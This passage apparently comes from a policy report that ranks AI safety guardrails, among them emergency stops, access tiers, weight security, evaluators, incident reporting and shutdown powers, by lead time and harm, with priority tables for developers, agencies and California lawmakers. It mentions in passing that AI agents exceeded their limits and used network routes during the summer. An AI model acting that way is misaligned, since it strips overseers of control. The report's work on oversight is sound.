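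| Rehearsed stop | Days, for one test | 3 months or more across a company |
| Tiered access | At release, for hand-picked partners | About 2 months for public filters, longer for open applications |
| Protection of model weights | Weeks, for basic limits | 2028 or 2029 against the most capable states |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Days, to repeat an existing test | 5 months to build one like Zero Energy |
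| Embedded evaluators | 2 months from pledge to contracts | 4 to more than 6 months from pledge to findings |
| Incident reporting | Weeks for a company's own rule, 10 days for an order under an existing power | 3 months to a year after signing, for a law |
| Waiting period before research use | A few weeks, in one company | Unknown, because it needs a law |
| Release delay or training pause | A day | As long as the repairs take |
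| Emergency shutdown | A few months, for a company's own procedure | Unknown in most places, because officials need a law |

A small investigation can be faster for evaluators than a full programme. The METR and Redwood pilot lasted three weeks. The public summary appeared only on October 22, ten weeks after the pilot ended, but OpenAI had the full 61-page report, so a guardrail can help the company well before the public learns anything from it.

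The table also shows a case where the formula fails. A release delay takes only a day to start, so w/p would rank it first for almost any harm rate, but the formula leaves out what customers lose while the delay lasts. Delays therefore need a separate decision, based on whether the model is too dangerous to use before the other guardrails are ready.

### An illustrative order

The priority orders below are based on these lead times, rough judgements about harm, and three assumptions: a frontier developer is about to release a stronger model, nobody has strong evidence of an imminent theft by a state, and agents still occasionally exceed their limits.

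| Who decides | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Close test networks, replace shared credentials, set a rule for stopping unexplained runs, adopt 48-hour reports | Finish access tiers for the new model, basic weight protection and company-wide logs, sign contracts with evaluators | Rehearse a company-wide stop, act on the first evaluators' findings |
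| Agency with existing powers | Staff one contact point at all hours, demand reports where the law allows | Sort reports by urgency, run existing cyber tests on each new model | Set thresholds that link results to action, open a register of auditors |
| Legislature | Agree a narrow text on incident reports and the duty to look for incidents | Pass that text and fund the agency that enforces it | Settle audits and emergency powers with expiry dates |

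The developer's order mostly follows the worked example. Network limits come first because they take only days to set up and close the routes that agents used in the summer. The stopping rule also takes days, and without it even a correct alert may achieve nothing. Logs move up the order because reporting and evaluation both depend on them. If the access tiers aren't ready in time, the developer should delay the release.

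The developer's row leaves out protecting model weights from states because that work won't be finished within 180 days. A separate team should still start it on the first day, because a company following a six-month plan might otherwise never begin longer projects.

An agency can help most by reducing delays in communication, such as the 12 days Australia took to contact OpenAI after the Medicare email. California's Office of Emergency Services can also use the summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use that large developers must normally send it every three months, according to the National Law Review. Tests rank below the contact point because they need scarce specialists, though an agency with agreements like those of the US centre can repeat existing tests quickly.

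Registering auditors takes longer, but California now has the legal power to do it. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on AI auditors, and has ordered agencies to speed up both. The agencies can also prepare proposals quickly. Newsom ordered recommendations on September 18 with a deadline of November 16, according to CalMatters, and he released them on November 18.

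Legislatures only partly control their own timetables. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has since drafted a bill, which he wants lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on December 7, so if the 30 days run from his request on November 23, they would have about two weeks to debate outside oversight and an emergency shutdown power.

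Splitting the bill would let the easier part start sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reporting clause takes one month to agree and emergency powers take another six, and that going without them causes 6 and 12 units of harm a month respectively. In one bill, both wait seven months and the total harm is 18 × 7 = 126 units. In two bills, the total is 6 × 1 + 12 × 7 = 90 units. The political argument for one bill is that legislators who want the reporting clause may accept emergency powers to get it, and the powers may never pass alone. If splitting the bill meant that they never passed, the extra harm after month seven would cancel the 36 units saved within three months.

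### Judgements that would change the order

The developer's order depends most on how scarce the new model's capabilities are. If open-weight models already offered half of what the access tiers restrict, the harm rate in the example would fall from 16 to 8. Access tiers would then drop behind reporting and tie with embedded evaluators.

Evidence that a state was trying to copy the weights would make weight security a higher priority. The developer should move its best security engineers to that work, even if this slows work on access tiers, and consider delaying the training of a model it can't protect. A stronger model could justify the same decision without any sign of an attack, because its theft would do more damage.

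For an agency, the choice depends on whether it has the legal power to compel reports, as the US road-safety regulator has done. An agency without that power can only ask for reports, and its effort might be better spent on tests if developers have already agreed to them.

A separate reporting clause is worthwhile if California's legislature has the votes to pass it as an urgency measure or in a special session. If legislators have to use an ordinary bill in 2027, separating the clause would achieve little, and developers' own 48-hour rules would have to cover the time until January 2028.
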